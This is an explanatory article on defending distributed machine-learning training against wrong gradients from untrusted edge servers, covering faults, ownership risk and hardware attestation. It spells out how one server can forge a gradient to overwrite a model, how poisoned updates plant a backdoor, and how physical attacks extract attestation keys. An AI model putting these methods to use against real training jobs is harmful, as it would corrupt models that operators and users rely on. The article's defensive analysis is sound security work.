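# Training machine-learning models on edge servers of unknown origin: wrong gradients and how to defend against them

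## How distributed training works and how one bad server can spoil it

In distributed training, many computers share the work of fitting a machine-learning model. The model is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers in many small steps to reduce the model's errors on example data. Each step needs a correction called a gradient, which takes a lot of arithmetic to compute. Sharing that arithmetic saves time, and each machine needs less memory because it handles only a small portion of the examples used in a step. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) notes that Google reportedly used 16,000 processors to train one image classifier as early as 2012.

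Usually a single organisation runs all the machines. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, contrast this with training at the edge of the network, where the party running the job can often only partly trust the participants. An edge server is a computer near users or sensors, outside any central data centre, and it often belongs to somebody else. Xia, Tao and Li (2020), in *Defenses against Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Deep Neural Networks*, wrote that the edge environment "includes many servers from unknown sources that are not always trustful", and that such servers may send wrong gradients.

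### One round of training

The party that runs the job and keeps the official copy of the model is the coordinator; the research literature usually calls its machine the parameter server. The machines that compute gradients are the workers. A round begins when the coordinator sends the current parameters to every worker. Each worker runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error and computes a gradient, which holds one number per parameter and shows how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. The workers send their gradients back. The coordinator averages them, moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the error, and starts the next round. In the notation of Xia and colleagues, slightly simplified:

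w(t+1) = w(t) − γ·A(g1, …, gn)

Here w(t) stands for the parameters at the start of round t and w(t+1) for the parameters after it. The n workers send gradients g1 to gn, and the aggregation function A combines them into one. In ordinary training, A is the plain average, (g1 + … + gn)/n. The learning rate γ is a small positive number that sets the step length. The minus sign is there because a gradient points towards greater error.

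Suppose a model has a single parameter, now at 5, and a learning rate of 0.1. Ten workers each send a gradient of 1.0. The average is 1.0, so the parameter moves from 5 to 4.9. Real training updates millions or billions of parameters this way at once.

Honest workers rarely send identical gradients, because each computes a noisy estimate from its own random batch. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest estimates are right on average, and they point out that the scatter shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves it. Scatter matters for security because it makes a wrong gradient harder to distinguish from an honest one.

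Some workers send no gradient. Blanchard and colleagues have the coordinator count a missing gradient as zero, while Xia and colleagues prefer a time limit, after which the coordinator leaves the worker out of that round. The choice slightly changes the average. If one of the ten workers above sends nothing, counting its gradient as zero gives an average of 0.9, and leaving it out gives 1.0.

Many systems also let workers take several training steps on their own before reporting, which reduces traffic. The workers then send back a changed model instead of a gradient, and the word "update" covers both.

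### Three jobs for an edge server

Edge computing moves computation from distant data centres to machines close to where people and sensors produce data. The European Commission's *Edge Observatory*, which tracks edge deployment in Europe, counts a server as an edge node if it responds in under 20 milliseconds and is physically closer to its users than a central data centre is. In *EdgeFaaS*, Vadnere, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe edge resources as highly diverse in capability and spread across many users. They tested their software on more than 100 scattered sensors, edge servers and cloud services.

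An edge server may be a worker in a training job, computing gradients exactly as in the round above. Most research on wrong gradients is about servers in this role.

The server may instead be an aggregator, a machine that combines other machines' updates. *Hybrid Hierarchical Federated Learning over 5G/NextG Wireless Networking* (2026) describes the usual schedule. Each device takes E training steps on its own data and sends the resulting model to a nearby edge server, which averages the models it receives. The devices and edge server repeat this G times before the edge server sends one combined model to the central server, which averages the models from all the edge servers. If E is 5 and G is 4, each device takes 20 steps between central averaging rounds. Because the central server receives only one model from each edge server, a bad aggregator with a hundred honest devices beneath it can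 replace the work of all of them.

The remaining job is to hold one slice of a model too large for a single machine. In pipeline parallelism, each machine keeps a few consecutive layers of the neural network. It receives intermediate results, called activations, from the machine before it, applies its own layers and passes the output on. Gradients of those activations then travel back along the chain. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters this way, with up to 176 workers. They stress that a corrupted signal goes straight into the next machine's computation. The error can grow along the way and become visible only several stages later, where a check would flag an honest machine. A defence that relies on careful averaging of gradients can't help between two stages, because nothing is averaged there.

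Distributed training can also split the model itself between a device and a server, which suits phones and small sensors. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *HASFL* that such devices cannot train even a compact model such as Gemini Nano-2, which has 3.25 billion parameters. In the arrangement they study, the device runs only the first layers on its private data and sends the activations and the correct labels to an edge server. The server runs the remaining layers, measures the error, updates its own part of the model and returns gradients that the device uses to update the rest. In this arrangement, wrong gradients pass from the server to every device attached to it.

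### Assigned data and private data

The coordinator may own the training data and send each worker a portion, or the workers may hold data that never leaves their servers. The available defences depend heavily on which arrangement is used.

Projects that borrow computing power normally assign data to the servers. Federated learning uses private data instead. Google researchers proposed this method so that people's data could stay on their own devices. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, give the example of Google's phone keyboard. They also warn that outsiders can easily reprogram the owners' devices and take full control of them, whereas a cloud provider can protect its machines through hardware, system design and monitoring.

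When the coordinator has handed out the data, it can check a worker by recomputing the gradient from the same parameters and examples, and the two results should match. It can also give the same examples to several workers. Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, build a defence on such overlap. They divide the dataset into as many subsets as there are devices and have each device compute gradients on d of the subsets in every round. With d set to 5, five devices work on each subset, and every device does five times the minimum work. The overlap brings the honest messages closer together, so a false one can't stray as far without standing out. Assigning data at random helps even without overlap, because workers then get similar slices of the dataset and produce similar gradients.

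Most of this is lost when workers keep their data private. The coordinator cannot redo a computation on examples it has never seen, or give those examples to a second worker. Honest gradients also differ more from one another, because workers' data can differ. Li and colleagues give the example of data from different regions, which has different characteristics. Xia and colleagues prove that their defences work if honest gradients stay close together. They concede that this condition may not hold when workers keep secret datasets, and they leave that case to later work. A worker can also do every calculation correctly and still produce a wrong gradient, because its examples have false labels.

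*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) sorts the defences into three families. Redundancy-based defences require honest workers to share the same training set. Suspicion-based defences require the coordinator to hold data of the same kind as the workers' data. Statistical defences use only the gradients that arrive, and they are the only family the paper keeps when data must stay private.

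### What makes a server Byzantine

A Byzantine server is one that may send anything, whether through a fault or malice. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city. They must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. The traitors represent broken computer components that may give conflicting information to different parts of a system. Such components are harder to handle than ones that simply stop.

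Lamport and colleagues required that all loyal generals adopt the same plan and that a few traitors be unable to make that plan a bad one. Distributed training with a reliable coordinator doesn't need the first requirement, since the coordinator decides alone, but a few faulty workers could still lead it to a bad decision. Lamport and colleagues could suggest a majority vote for a choice between attack and retreat. Gradients, however, are long lists of decimal numbers, and two honest ones rarely match unless the workers had the same examples, so there are usually no matching votes to form a majority.

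Blanchard and colleagues brought the idea to synchronous distributed machine learning in 2017. The conference version of their work, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), lists software bugs, network delays, biased local data and deliberate attackers as possible causes of wrong gradients. Guerraoui and colleagues call the accidental ones "erroneous" and the forged ones "malicious". Both count as Byzantine because the coordinator sees only the numbers and cannot tell from them whether a gradient was forged.

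Xia and colleagues estimate that hardware faults occur about once every several months. They would ignore these faults, arguing that a ruined model can serve as a new random starting point. That is reasonable for the small image classifiers in their experiments, but in a training run that lasts weeks, restarting from random parameters would waste most of the budget.

The usual mathematical model assumes much worse behavior than any accident would cause. Blanchard and colleagues let the Byzantine workers see every honest gradient, know the coordinator's aggregation rule and work together. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker choose different machines in every round. Few real attackers have such powers, but a guarantee that holds against them also covers a faulty memory chip. But Xia and colleagues, like most of the field, require the corrupted share α, the fraction of servers that are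 Byzantine, to stay below one half.

### Why plain averaging fails

Plain averaging breaks down long before half the servers are bad. One is enough.

Suppose one of n servers is Byzantine and its controller wants the average to equal some value r. Let S be the sum of the other servers' gradients and x the number the bad server sends. The average is (S + x)/n, which equals r when x = n·r − S. This is the attack Xia and colleagues describe.

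If nine of ten servers send 1.0, S is 9. To make the average −1, the tenth server sends 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The coordinator then computes (9 − 19)/10 = −1. In the earlier example, the parameter moves from 5 to 5.1 instead of 4.9. If the attacker does the same in each round, training runs backwards.

The attacker can also set the parameter to any value w* in a single round by making r equal to (w(t) − w*)/γ. Moving the parameter from 5 to 0, for example, requires r = 50, so the bad server sends 500 − 9 = 491. The same calculation works separately for every parameter, so one server can overwrite the whole model.

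Adding more honest servers does not help. If 999 of a thousand servers send 1.0, the bad one has to send −1,999 to make the average −1, which is no harder than sending the −19 it would need among ten. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single attacker can control the outcome of any rule that multiplies the gradients by fixed non-zero weights and adds them up, because it can divide what it sends by its own weight. A coordinator that weights servers by the size of their datasets is therefore just as exposed. Chen and colleagues note that averaging a random selection of the gradients also fails, at least against an attacker who knows which ones the coordinator will draw.

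A server must know S to hit r exactly, but a rough guess works nearly as well. A guess that is off by 0.5 shifts the average of ten gradients by only 0.05. Ruining the model requires no knowledge at all. If a software bug makes one server send 1,000,000, the average rises to 100,000.9 and the parameter ends up near −9,995.

Blanchard and colleagues remark that the coordinator could undo all this by giving the bad server a weight of zero, if it knew which server was bad. A gradient of −19 is easy to spot among nine gradients of 1.0, and robust aggregation rules, which limit how far a minority of wrong updates can move the result, rely on such differences. But suppose the nine honest gradients range from −3 to 5 and still add up to 9. A tenth server that sends −3 then looks like any other, and it lowers the average from 1.0 to 0.6. The model still improves, but more slowly, and the coordinator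 can't tell from that round's gradients which server is to blame.

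## Estimating how exposed a training job is

A coordinator that can't tell from the gradients which server is bad needs to estimate beforehand how many bad servers to expect. This number depends on how likely each server is to go wrong and on whether several are likely to go wrong together. Both are hard to judge for edge servers of unknown origin, because the coordinator doesn't know who made them, who owns and runs them, or what software they run.

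### Why unknown origin raises the risk

In a data centre with one owner, every machine goes through the same tests. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine at one cloud platform. After the manufacturers test the chips, the platform stress-tests each new machine and has it train a small language model whose correct outputs the platform already knows. It tests the machine again whenever a customer returns it. Meta (2025) tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and runs quicker checks alongside live work.

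Servers that belong to strangers go through no common vetting. Some owners may test theirs carefully while others never do, and the servers look the same from the outside.

Strangers can also have physical access to the servers. Dang and colleagues list theft, altered firmware (the low-level software that starts a device) and faked sensor readings among the dangers at the edge. Someone with physical access, who may well be the owner, can swap a server's storage and restart it with different software, while the coordinator can detect only that the server went offline for a while.

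Edge devices often run old software with known security holes. Unknown software also makes faults harder to recognise, because healthy machines with different set-ups give slightly different answers. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied faulty graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, at the technology company ByteDance. Moving a job from 64 healthy GPUs to 128 changed the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, by more than a faulty GPU did. ByteDance's engineers could remove such differences by fixing the software settings and the order of calculations on every machine. A coordinator has much less control over strangers' servers, so harmless differences between them can mask a fault.

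Maintenance matters because GPUs wear out. Zheng and colleagues recorded when their defective GPUs began to miscalculate. Tests before deployment caught 25% of the cases. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment and a further 10% within six months, but 40% appeared only after around a year. The timing depends on the type of GPU, its cooling, its workload and its maintenance. A coordinator rarely knows these details, or even the age, of a stranger's server.

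More servers take part in a job when any server can join and servers constantly come and go. Suppose a job has twenty places and one server in a hundred is bad. If the same twenty servers stay throughout, the chance that at least one is bad is 18%. If new servers fill all the places every week for ten weeks, 200 servers take part and the chance rises to 87%.

A stable fleet has fewer faulty machines over time. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 incidents caused by faulty GPUs in ByteDance's own training jobs in the first half of the monitoring period and 5 in the second, as engineers removed the machines at fault. An open project, by contrast, keeps receiving machines it has never seen, and the owner of an expelled server may be able to register it again under another name. Testing servers before admitting them can also miss faults. One of ByteDance's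 faulty GPUs passed every offline test after a reboot, and the fault came back a month later.

When anyone can join a training job, its operator also can't tell who owns the accounts. Twenty accounts may belong to twenty people, to one hosting company, or to a single attacker carrying out a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent participants.

Finally, an update from the edge may pass through a gateway and an aggregator before it reaches the coordinator. If each machine has a 1% chance of being bad, a path with three machines has about a 3% chance of including a bad one. Digital signatures let the coordinator detect when a router alters an update, but they do little against a bad aggregator, because an aggregator is supposed to replace many updates with one. Dang and colleagues expect gateways and roadside servers to attract attackers for this reason.

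### Silent data corruption

Hardware faults can cause wrong gradients even without an attacker. Xia and colleagues thought such faults too rare and too harmless to need a defence. Large companies have since measured how often their hardware produces silent data corruption, meaning wrong results with no error message. For a small training job, the companies' figures support the claim that these faults are rare better than the claim that they are harmless.

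*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) collects the best-known reports. Silent data corruption disrupted Google's training of its Gemini models every one to two weeks, and Meta counted six such disruptions in a 54-day run. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. Meta estimates about one such fault per thousand devices. It contrasts this with random bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays, which engineers had reduced to one per million. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), an account of Meta's move to AMD GPUs, lists silent data corruption among the new kinds of failure that its engineers had to resolve.

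The expected time between incidents depends on how many GPUs a job uses. ByteDance's figures work out to one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which fits Google's experience. A job on twenty edge servers with one GPU each would have one about every eleven years. Xia and colleagues' guess of one fault every several months would be about right for several hundred well-tested GPUs.

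The average doesn't show that errors can recur on the same GPUs. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues found came from lasting defects, and the errors returned after anything from seconds to days. Starting again from a ruined model, as Xia and colleagues suggested, doesn't help if the faulty GPU is still in the job. It also depends on somebody noticing the damage, and only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

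Ma and colleagues measured gradient errors on 15 real machines that had failed the cloud platform's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine doing identical training, and copied the healthy machine's parameters onto the faulty one after every step to isolate the effect of a single step. The faulty machines' gradients were nearly right. In the worst case, the length of the error (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was 5.1% of the length of the true gradient.

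When they then let the errors build up, the loss on the faulty machines stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy ones, while the parameters drifted steadily apart. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a particular task) usually worked well too. But on one machine, the loss jumped suddenly near the end of fine-tuning on a set of reading questions. The resulting model got none of the test questions right, against 91% for the healthy machine's model. The same machine produced normal results on other tasks. Most of these real faults did little harm, but nothing indicated in advance which one would ruin a model.

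The way computers store numbers explains how a tiny fault can do so much damage. Training often uses a format called bfloat16, which resembles scientific notation: some bits hold the leading digits and others hold an exponent. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give the effect of flipping exponent bit number j, counting from zero:

- if the bit was 0, the value grows by a factor of 2^(2^j)
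- if the bit was 1, the value shrinks by the same factor

In a gradient entry of 0.001, exponent bit 3 is 0, so flipping it multiplies the value by 2^8, or 256, and gives 0.256. Flipping bit 7, the highest, gives about 3.4 × 10^35. Gradient entries are usually small, and small numbers have more zeros among the exponent bits that matter here, so flips tend to enlarge them. Averaging then carries the enlarged value into the shared model.

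Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately corrupted calculations while training small language models on one GPU. Faults during gradient computation raised the gradient's length from about 2 to between 100 and 10^19. They injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them, so the experiment shows how severe a fault can be but is little help in estimating how often faults occur.

Watching the loss isn't a reliable way to catch these faults. Xia, Xu and colleagues also corrupted the stage before the gradients, in which the model makes its predictions. Faults in the numbers that determine how strongly each word attends to other words barely changed the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end of training. Faults in most other places caused bigger jumps in the loss, which faded. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, likewise found that the loss often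 looked normal while the faults were corrupting the training. Software can easily spot infinity and "not a number", but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated defects in a data-centre GPU, found that only 1.01% of the silent errors produced either value.

Standard hardware tests miss many faulty GPUs, more than 60% according to Zheng and colleagues. In Lei and colleagues' comparison, the vendor's tests found 2 of 8 faulty machines, but these eight had already passed an earlier round of testing, so they were probably harder than average to catch. Some faults appear only with certain inputs, and even then not every time. On one faulty GPU, the researchers repeated the same small training run 50 times and got a wrong result once.

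All these measurements come from data centres, and edge hardware could be better or worse. Zheng and colleagues report that sustained heavy computation seems to age GPUs through electrical stress, so a lightly used edge server might last longer. But it might also sit in a hot cupboard, and it may never have had the early tests that caught a quarter of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Meta's rate of one in a thousand is a reasonable first guess. It gives a 2% chance of at least one faulty GPU among twenty and a 63% chance among a thousand.

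### Simple kinds of wrong gradient

The kind of wrong gradient a bad server sends matters as much as how often it sends one. Xia and colleagues' 2020 experiments tested random noise, wrong labels and a single altered number. Reversed and out-of-date gradients are also common in practice or in tests. The ten-server example, in which honest servers send 1.0, shows how these errors differ.

A server that sends random noise replaces its gradient with numbers unrelated to the data. If the noise averages zero, the mean of all ten gradients averages 0.9 over many rounds, and training slows slightly. The size of the noise matters more, because noise that typically reaches 100 in either direction moves the mean by about 10 each round, far more than the honest signal of 0.9.

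Wrong labels produce a more believable gradient because the server computes it correctly. Xia and colleagues shuffled the labels on the bad workers' data. Random labels push a model towards guessing, while swapping every yes and no pushes it towards the opposite of the right answer. An honest owner can also introduce wrong labels through a badly set-up sensor or a spreadsheet mistake.

Altering one coordinate means changing a single number in the gradient. Suppose a gradient has a million entries of 1. Changing one of them to 100 adds only about half a percent to the gradient's length, so a check on overall size would probably miss it. But the server's contribution to that parameter's update would be a hundred times too large. A flipped bit in memory can cause this kind of error.

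A server that reverses the sign of its gradient sends −1.0 instead of 1.0. If a share α of the servers do this, the average is 1 − 2α. With one server in ten it falls to 0.8, with half it reaches zero and training stops, and beyond half the model gets worse. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) includes reversed gradients among the standard test attacks, along with sending the same constant every time. Faults can also reverse signs. The GPU that Lei and colleagues examined most closely sometimes returned a large number with the wrong sign, and at other times returned nearly zero or infinity.

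An out-of-date gradient was correct when the server computed it, but it can be wrong by the time it arrives. Suppose the best value for a parameter is 4.5. A slow server starts work when the parameter is 5 and correctly finds that it should go down. By the time its gradient arrives, other servers have brought the parameter to 4.4, so the late gradient pushes it further from 4.5. Slow links often cause this at the edge, and an attacker can cause it on purpose by resending an old update. Dang and colleagues warn that anomalies are harder to trace when the coordinator doesn't wait for every server.

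These simple cases make useful first tests, but a competent attacker would send gradients designed to slip past robust aggregation rules.

### Wrecking a model and planting a backdoor

The wrong gradients described above mostly make a model worse at everything. The coordinator can often detect this damage by testing the model on held-out examples. It can then go back to an earlier saved copy, losing some days of computing time.

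A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. For example, an attacker might want a traffic camera to overlook any vehicle with a certain sticker. The attacker's servers train on ordinary pictures with correct labels, mixed with pictures of stickered vehicles labelled "empty road". Their updates improve the model on ordinary traffic but also train it to miss stickered vehicles. If the coordinator's test pictures contain no stickers, the accuracy looks fine, and the harm begins only after the camera is in use.

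An exposure estimate should therefore treat wrecked models and backdoors separately. Hardware faults can wreck a model, but a random fault is very unlikely to produce a useful backdoor, so the risk of a backdoor depends on how many owners might be hostile and what they could gain. An attacker may also need fewer servers to plant a backdoor than to wreck the model, because honest servers have no pictures with the sticker and their gradients do little to correct what the model learns about it. So a training job may be exposed to a backdoor even if fewer than half its servers are bad.

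### Who owns the servers

Robust aggregation rules generally work only if fewer than half the servers are corrupted. Estimating the exposure of a job with twenty servers therefore means estimating the probability that ten or more are corrupted.

Suppose each of twenty servers is bad with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance of exactly k bad servers is C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k servers from twenty. The chance of exactly ten bad servers is about 6.4 in a million, and the chance of ten or more is about 7 in a million.

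Now suppose one supplier provides twelve of the twenty servers. There is still a 10% chance that the supplier is hostile or that someone breaks into the system it uses to manage its machines. If either happens, all twelve go bad together. The chance of ten or more bad servers is therefore also 10%, about 14,000 times as high as before.

Each server still has a one in ten chance of being bad, so the average number of bad servers is still two. The table applies the same calculation to other ownership patterns, assuming that each owner's servers go bad together and that different owners are independent.

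| Who owns the twenty servers | Chance of at least one bad server | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty owners with one each | 88% | 0.0007% |
| Five owners with four each | 41% | 0.9% |
| One owner with twelve, eight owners with one each | 61% | 10% |
| One owner with all twenty | 10% | 10% |

The middle column matters to a coordinator that uses plain averaging, since one bad server is enough to ruin the result. Having twenty separate owners is the worst arrangement in the table for that coordinator, but by far the best for one that uses a robust rule.

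Spreading the servers across more owners reduces the risk much more than using better servers. If the coordinator halves every server's probability of being bad from 0.1 to 0.05 but keeps the large supplier, the risk of losing the majority falls from 10% to 5%. If it instead keeps the original probabilities and replaces the supplier's twelve servers with servers from twelve independent owners, the risk falls to 7 in a million. With independent servers, each would need about a 34% probability of being bad for the risk to reach 10%.

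Shared software can have the same effect as a shared owner. Lei and colleagues caught what looked like a hardware fault but was a bug in the training software that wrote data to the wrong place in memory. Every server running the same version could have the same bug. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a faulty update spoils all twenty servers would be about 140 times the 7-in-a-million risk for independent servers.

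Some published guarantees make the same assumption of independence. An earlier defence called DETOX gives the same work to small groups of servers and takes a majority vote in each group. Konstantinidis and colleagues explain that its guarantees depend on the bad servers being a random selection, and they had already broken it with simple attacks that chose the bad servers more carefully. Two bad servers in a group of three, for example, control that group's vote. An attacker who controls one supplier's machines doesn't have a random selection either, and the coordinator may have put several of those machines in one group.

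### How much many small contributors help

All this arguably overstates the danger. If hundreds of people each contribute one server, each person has little influence on the model, and only a large conspiracy could control a majority of the servers.

The evidence on hardware faults partly supports this. The worst gradient error that Ma and colleagues measured was 5.1% of the true gradient. Averaging that gradient with correct ones from nineteen other servers would shrink the error to about 0.3%. They ran each model entirely on a faulty machine, so most of those faults would do even less harm in a larger group, where correct gradients from other servers would dilute the errors.

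Dilution fails under plain averaging because a single attacker can outweigh any number of honest servers, and a flipped exponent bit can do nearly as much damage. The coordinator therefore has to limit each update first. If it clips every gradient in the one-parameter example to between −2 and 2, one hostile server among ten can lower the average from 1.0 to 0.7, while one among 200 can lower it only to 0.985. But an owner with 120 of the 200 servers can lower it to −0.8, which makes the model worse every round. How much dilution helps therefore depends on the number of independent owners, however many servers they run.

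Documented attacks on real edge training jobs may also be few. The incidents at Google, Meta and ByteDance described above involved faulty hardware or software, with no attacker. Xia and colleagues simulated attackers by adding artificial errors to gradients on four GPUs, which shows what a hostile server could do but not how many exist. The shortage of known cases is only mildly reassuring, since a successful backdoor is meant to go unnoticed. Without more cases to estimate from, the 0.1 in the supplier calculation is an assumption. The figure is probably much lower for a hobby project that classifies birds than for a model that approves payments.

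Even without guessing that probability, a coordinator can count how many servers the largest owner controls, how many each hosting company hosts, and how many run each shared software version. If any of these groups includes at least half the servers, one failure affecting that whole group is enough to defeat a robust aggregation rule.

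## Deciding which servers to admit

A coordinator can reduce its risk of receiving wrong gradients by choosing which servers to admit before training begins. The strictest policy is to use only servers it owns, which excludes hostile owners and lets the coordinator test every machine in the same way. Faulty chips remain a risk, and Google, Meta and ByteDance have all found them in their own fleets. The policy also gives up other people's computing power, which is usually the reason for using edge servers.

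A looser policy admits named operators, such as universities or phone companies, that sign a contract. The coordinator then knows who is responsible for each server and how many servers each owner has. A named operator can still neglect its machines or let an intruder in. The policy also shuts out hobbyists and small firms, because checking an operator takes about as much work for two servers as for two hundred. This favours large suppliers, and a single large supplier was the main danger in the earlier calculation of server ownership.

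The coordinator can instead admit any server that passes a hardware-based check of its software, whoever owns it. How much computing power the coordinator loses by excluding other servers depends on the hardware the check requires. A trusted platform module (TPM), a small security component that stores keys and signs statements, is common in ordinary computers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) also shields a program from the rest of the machine while it runs, but it needs a processor found mostly in enterprise equipment. Requiring a TEE would therefore exclude many edge servers.

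Under the most open policy, the coordinator admits any server and judges it by its conduct. This turns no computing power away, though the coordinator has to use some to check the work. It offers no protection until a bad server has done something noticeable.

### How attestation works

The hardware check is called attestation: the server's hardware signs a statement about the software it is running. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe AMD's version, which protects a whole virtual machine. Applied to a training job, it would work like this:

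1. The coordinator prepares the training software and computes its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one byte.
2. When the server starts the software, a security processor inside the AMD chip computes the fingerprint of what it loads. This step is called measurement.
3. The security processor puts the fingerprint in a report, along with a fresh random number from the coordinator, so that the server can't reuse an old report. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret that AMD built into the chip.
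4. The coordinator uses AMD's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. It compares the two fingerprints and sends work only if they match.

A server that passes has loaded the coordinator's software, and the chip prevents the server's owner from altering that software's memory unnoticed. If this protection holds, the owner can't reverse a gradient's sign or replace the gradient with −19, because the approved software computes the gradient and adds a digital signature before the gradient leaves the protected memory.

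The check doesn't cover the data, so an owner can still run the approved program on falsely labelled examples. A coordinator that assigns the data can prevent this by having the program accept only examples signed by the coordinator, but this doesn't work for private data.

Attestation also doesn't show that the arithmetic is right. A worn-out chip can run the approved program and still miscalculate. Most training arithmetic happens on a GPU, and Asad and colleagues place attached devices outside the boundary that AMD's processor protects. The coordinator could extend the check to the GPU only if the GPU had its own attestation. Attestation doesn't catch software bugs either. Asad and colleagues write that "attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." It also can't prevent missing gradients, because the owner can switch the machine off at any time.

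Attestation depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake protected machine. A more ordinary danger is that the manufacturer makes mistakes. Asad and colleagues report that researchers forged attestation reports after combining firmware flaws to extract, from the first generation of chips with this technology, the secret behind the signing key.

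### A test of attestation in federated learning

Ariffin et al. (2025), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications*, combined attestation with a test of each participant's data. Their system, published in *PeerJ Computer Science*, trains a model to recognise types of internet traffic, such as email or Netflix. It accepts only participants on a fixed list and gives each one a trust score:

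- 15 points for an unaltered training program
- 5 points each for having the fewest running processes and the fewest open network ports
- 5 points if a scan finds no repeated pattern that could be a backdoor
- 10 points if a small model trained on its data scores best in its group on the coordinator's test, or 5 points if the model scores above 60%

In this hierarchical system, the participant with the highest score in each group becomes its aggregator, and a central server averages the groups' models. If some participants score below the group's median, they share 20% of the weight in the average and the others share 80%. A participant with an altered program must hand over its data for a trusted machine to train on, or leave.

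When four of the experiment's six participants trained on flipped labels, the new system reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 91.3% without an attack. Plain averaging fell to 4.7%. Krum, a robust rule that keeps the update closest to its neighbours, fell to 0.4%, but such a rule can't be expected to work when two thirds of the participants are attackers. With two attackers, the new system's advantage over Krum was much smaller, at 91.0% to 88.7%.

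The hardware check probably contributed little to the result against flipped labels. Participants who flipped labels ran the correct program, which left the test of the small models to expose them. The researchers also tried a weighted average that gave attackers less weight, assuming the coordinator already knew who they were. It reached 82.4% with four attackers, so most of the benefit came from identifying them.

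In the backdoor test with four attackers, the system blocked all five attempts, while two to four of the five succeeded against the other methods. Each attacker had put the same pattern into 20,000 examples, which made it easy for a scan to find. All six participants ran on one computer with a simulated TPM, so the experiment tested the scoring but not the security of real hardware. Training took 25% to 28% longer than with the other methods.

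### The owner can open the case

The main objection to attestation at the edge is that the server's owner can open the case. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design assumes the host machine's software may be malicious but whoever physically holds the machine is trustworthy. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) traces this assumption to cloud data centres and warns that it fits poorly where participants don't trust one another and often have no stable identity. It fits training on strangers' edge servers poorly for the same reasons.

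In 2025, researchers published several practical attacks that require physical access, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail. According to *Attestable Audit* (2026), TEE.fail can extract the keys that sign attestation reports, with equipment costing under a thousand dollars. Someone with a stolen key can run any software and send the coordinator a report that looks genuine. *Attestable Audit* concludes that a party with a reason to cheat should not host the hardware, which rules out admitting a stranger's server on the basis of its own attestation report.

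The manufacturers consider such attacks outside what their products promise to stop. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel also kept its position and listed its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 among those affected. In a notice about the earlier attacks, Intel (2025) offered partial protection against Battering RAM on some newer chips and told users to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that a lasting fix requires new encryption hardware inside the processor and that waiting for one isn't realistic.

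Attestation still helps against attackers who can't physically reach the machine, such as an intruder who breaks in over the network. It also detects outdated software on an honest owner's server. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the TEE.fail attack outside research. But a coordinator shouldn't treat a passed check as proof that an owner with a strong reason to cheat hasn't tampered with the server.

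One remedy is to find out who holds the machine. In Sakurai's proposed scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. After the normal attestation, the coordinator checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. A cheat can't pass off a home machine as one in the organisation's data centre, even with a key stolen from it, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the home machine's processor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

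Intel is developing a similar scheme for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that ties a machine to a named owner until an expiry date. Intel's tool sets that date five years ahead by default. Edge servers may change hands sooner, so a coordinator should ask for a shorter period.

With these certificates, the coordinator is again admitting named operators, but with better evidence of which machines they run. The certificates' value depends on how well the operator physically secures the machines. A certificate for a server in a guarded data centre is good evidence that strangers can't open it, but the same certificate for a server in a shop's back room mainly identifies who is responsible.

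### Making false identities expensive

Defences against Sybil attacks try to give every extra identity a cost, so that one attacker can't cheaply outnumber the honest servers.

The most direct approach is to verify identities. An attacker who wants to join under ten names then needs ten registered companies or ten sets of stolen documents. Ariffin et al. go further and admit only participants on a list fixed in advance, which includes each one's network address and certificate. This keeps out newly invented participants, but also honest newcomers.

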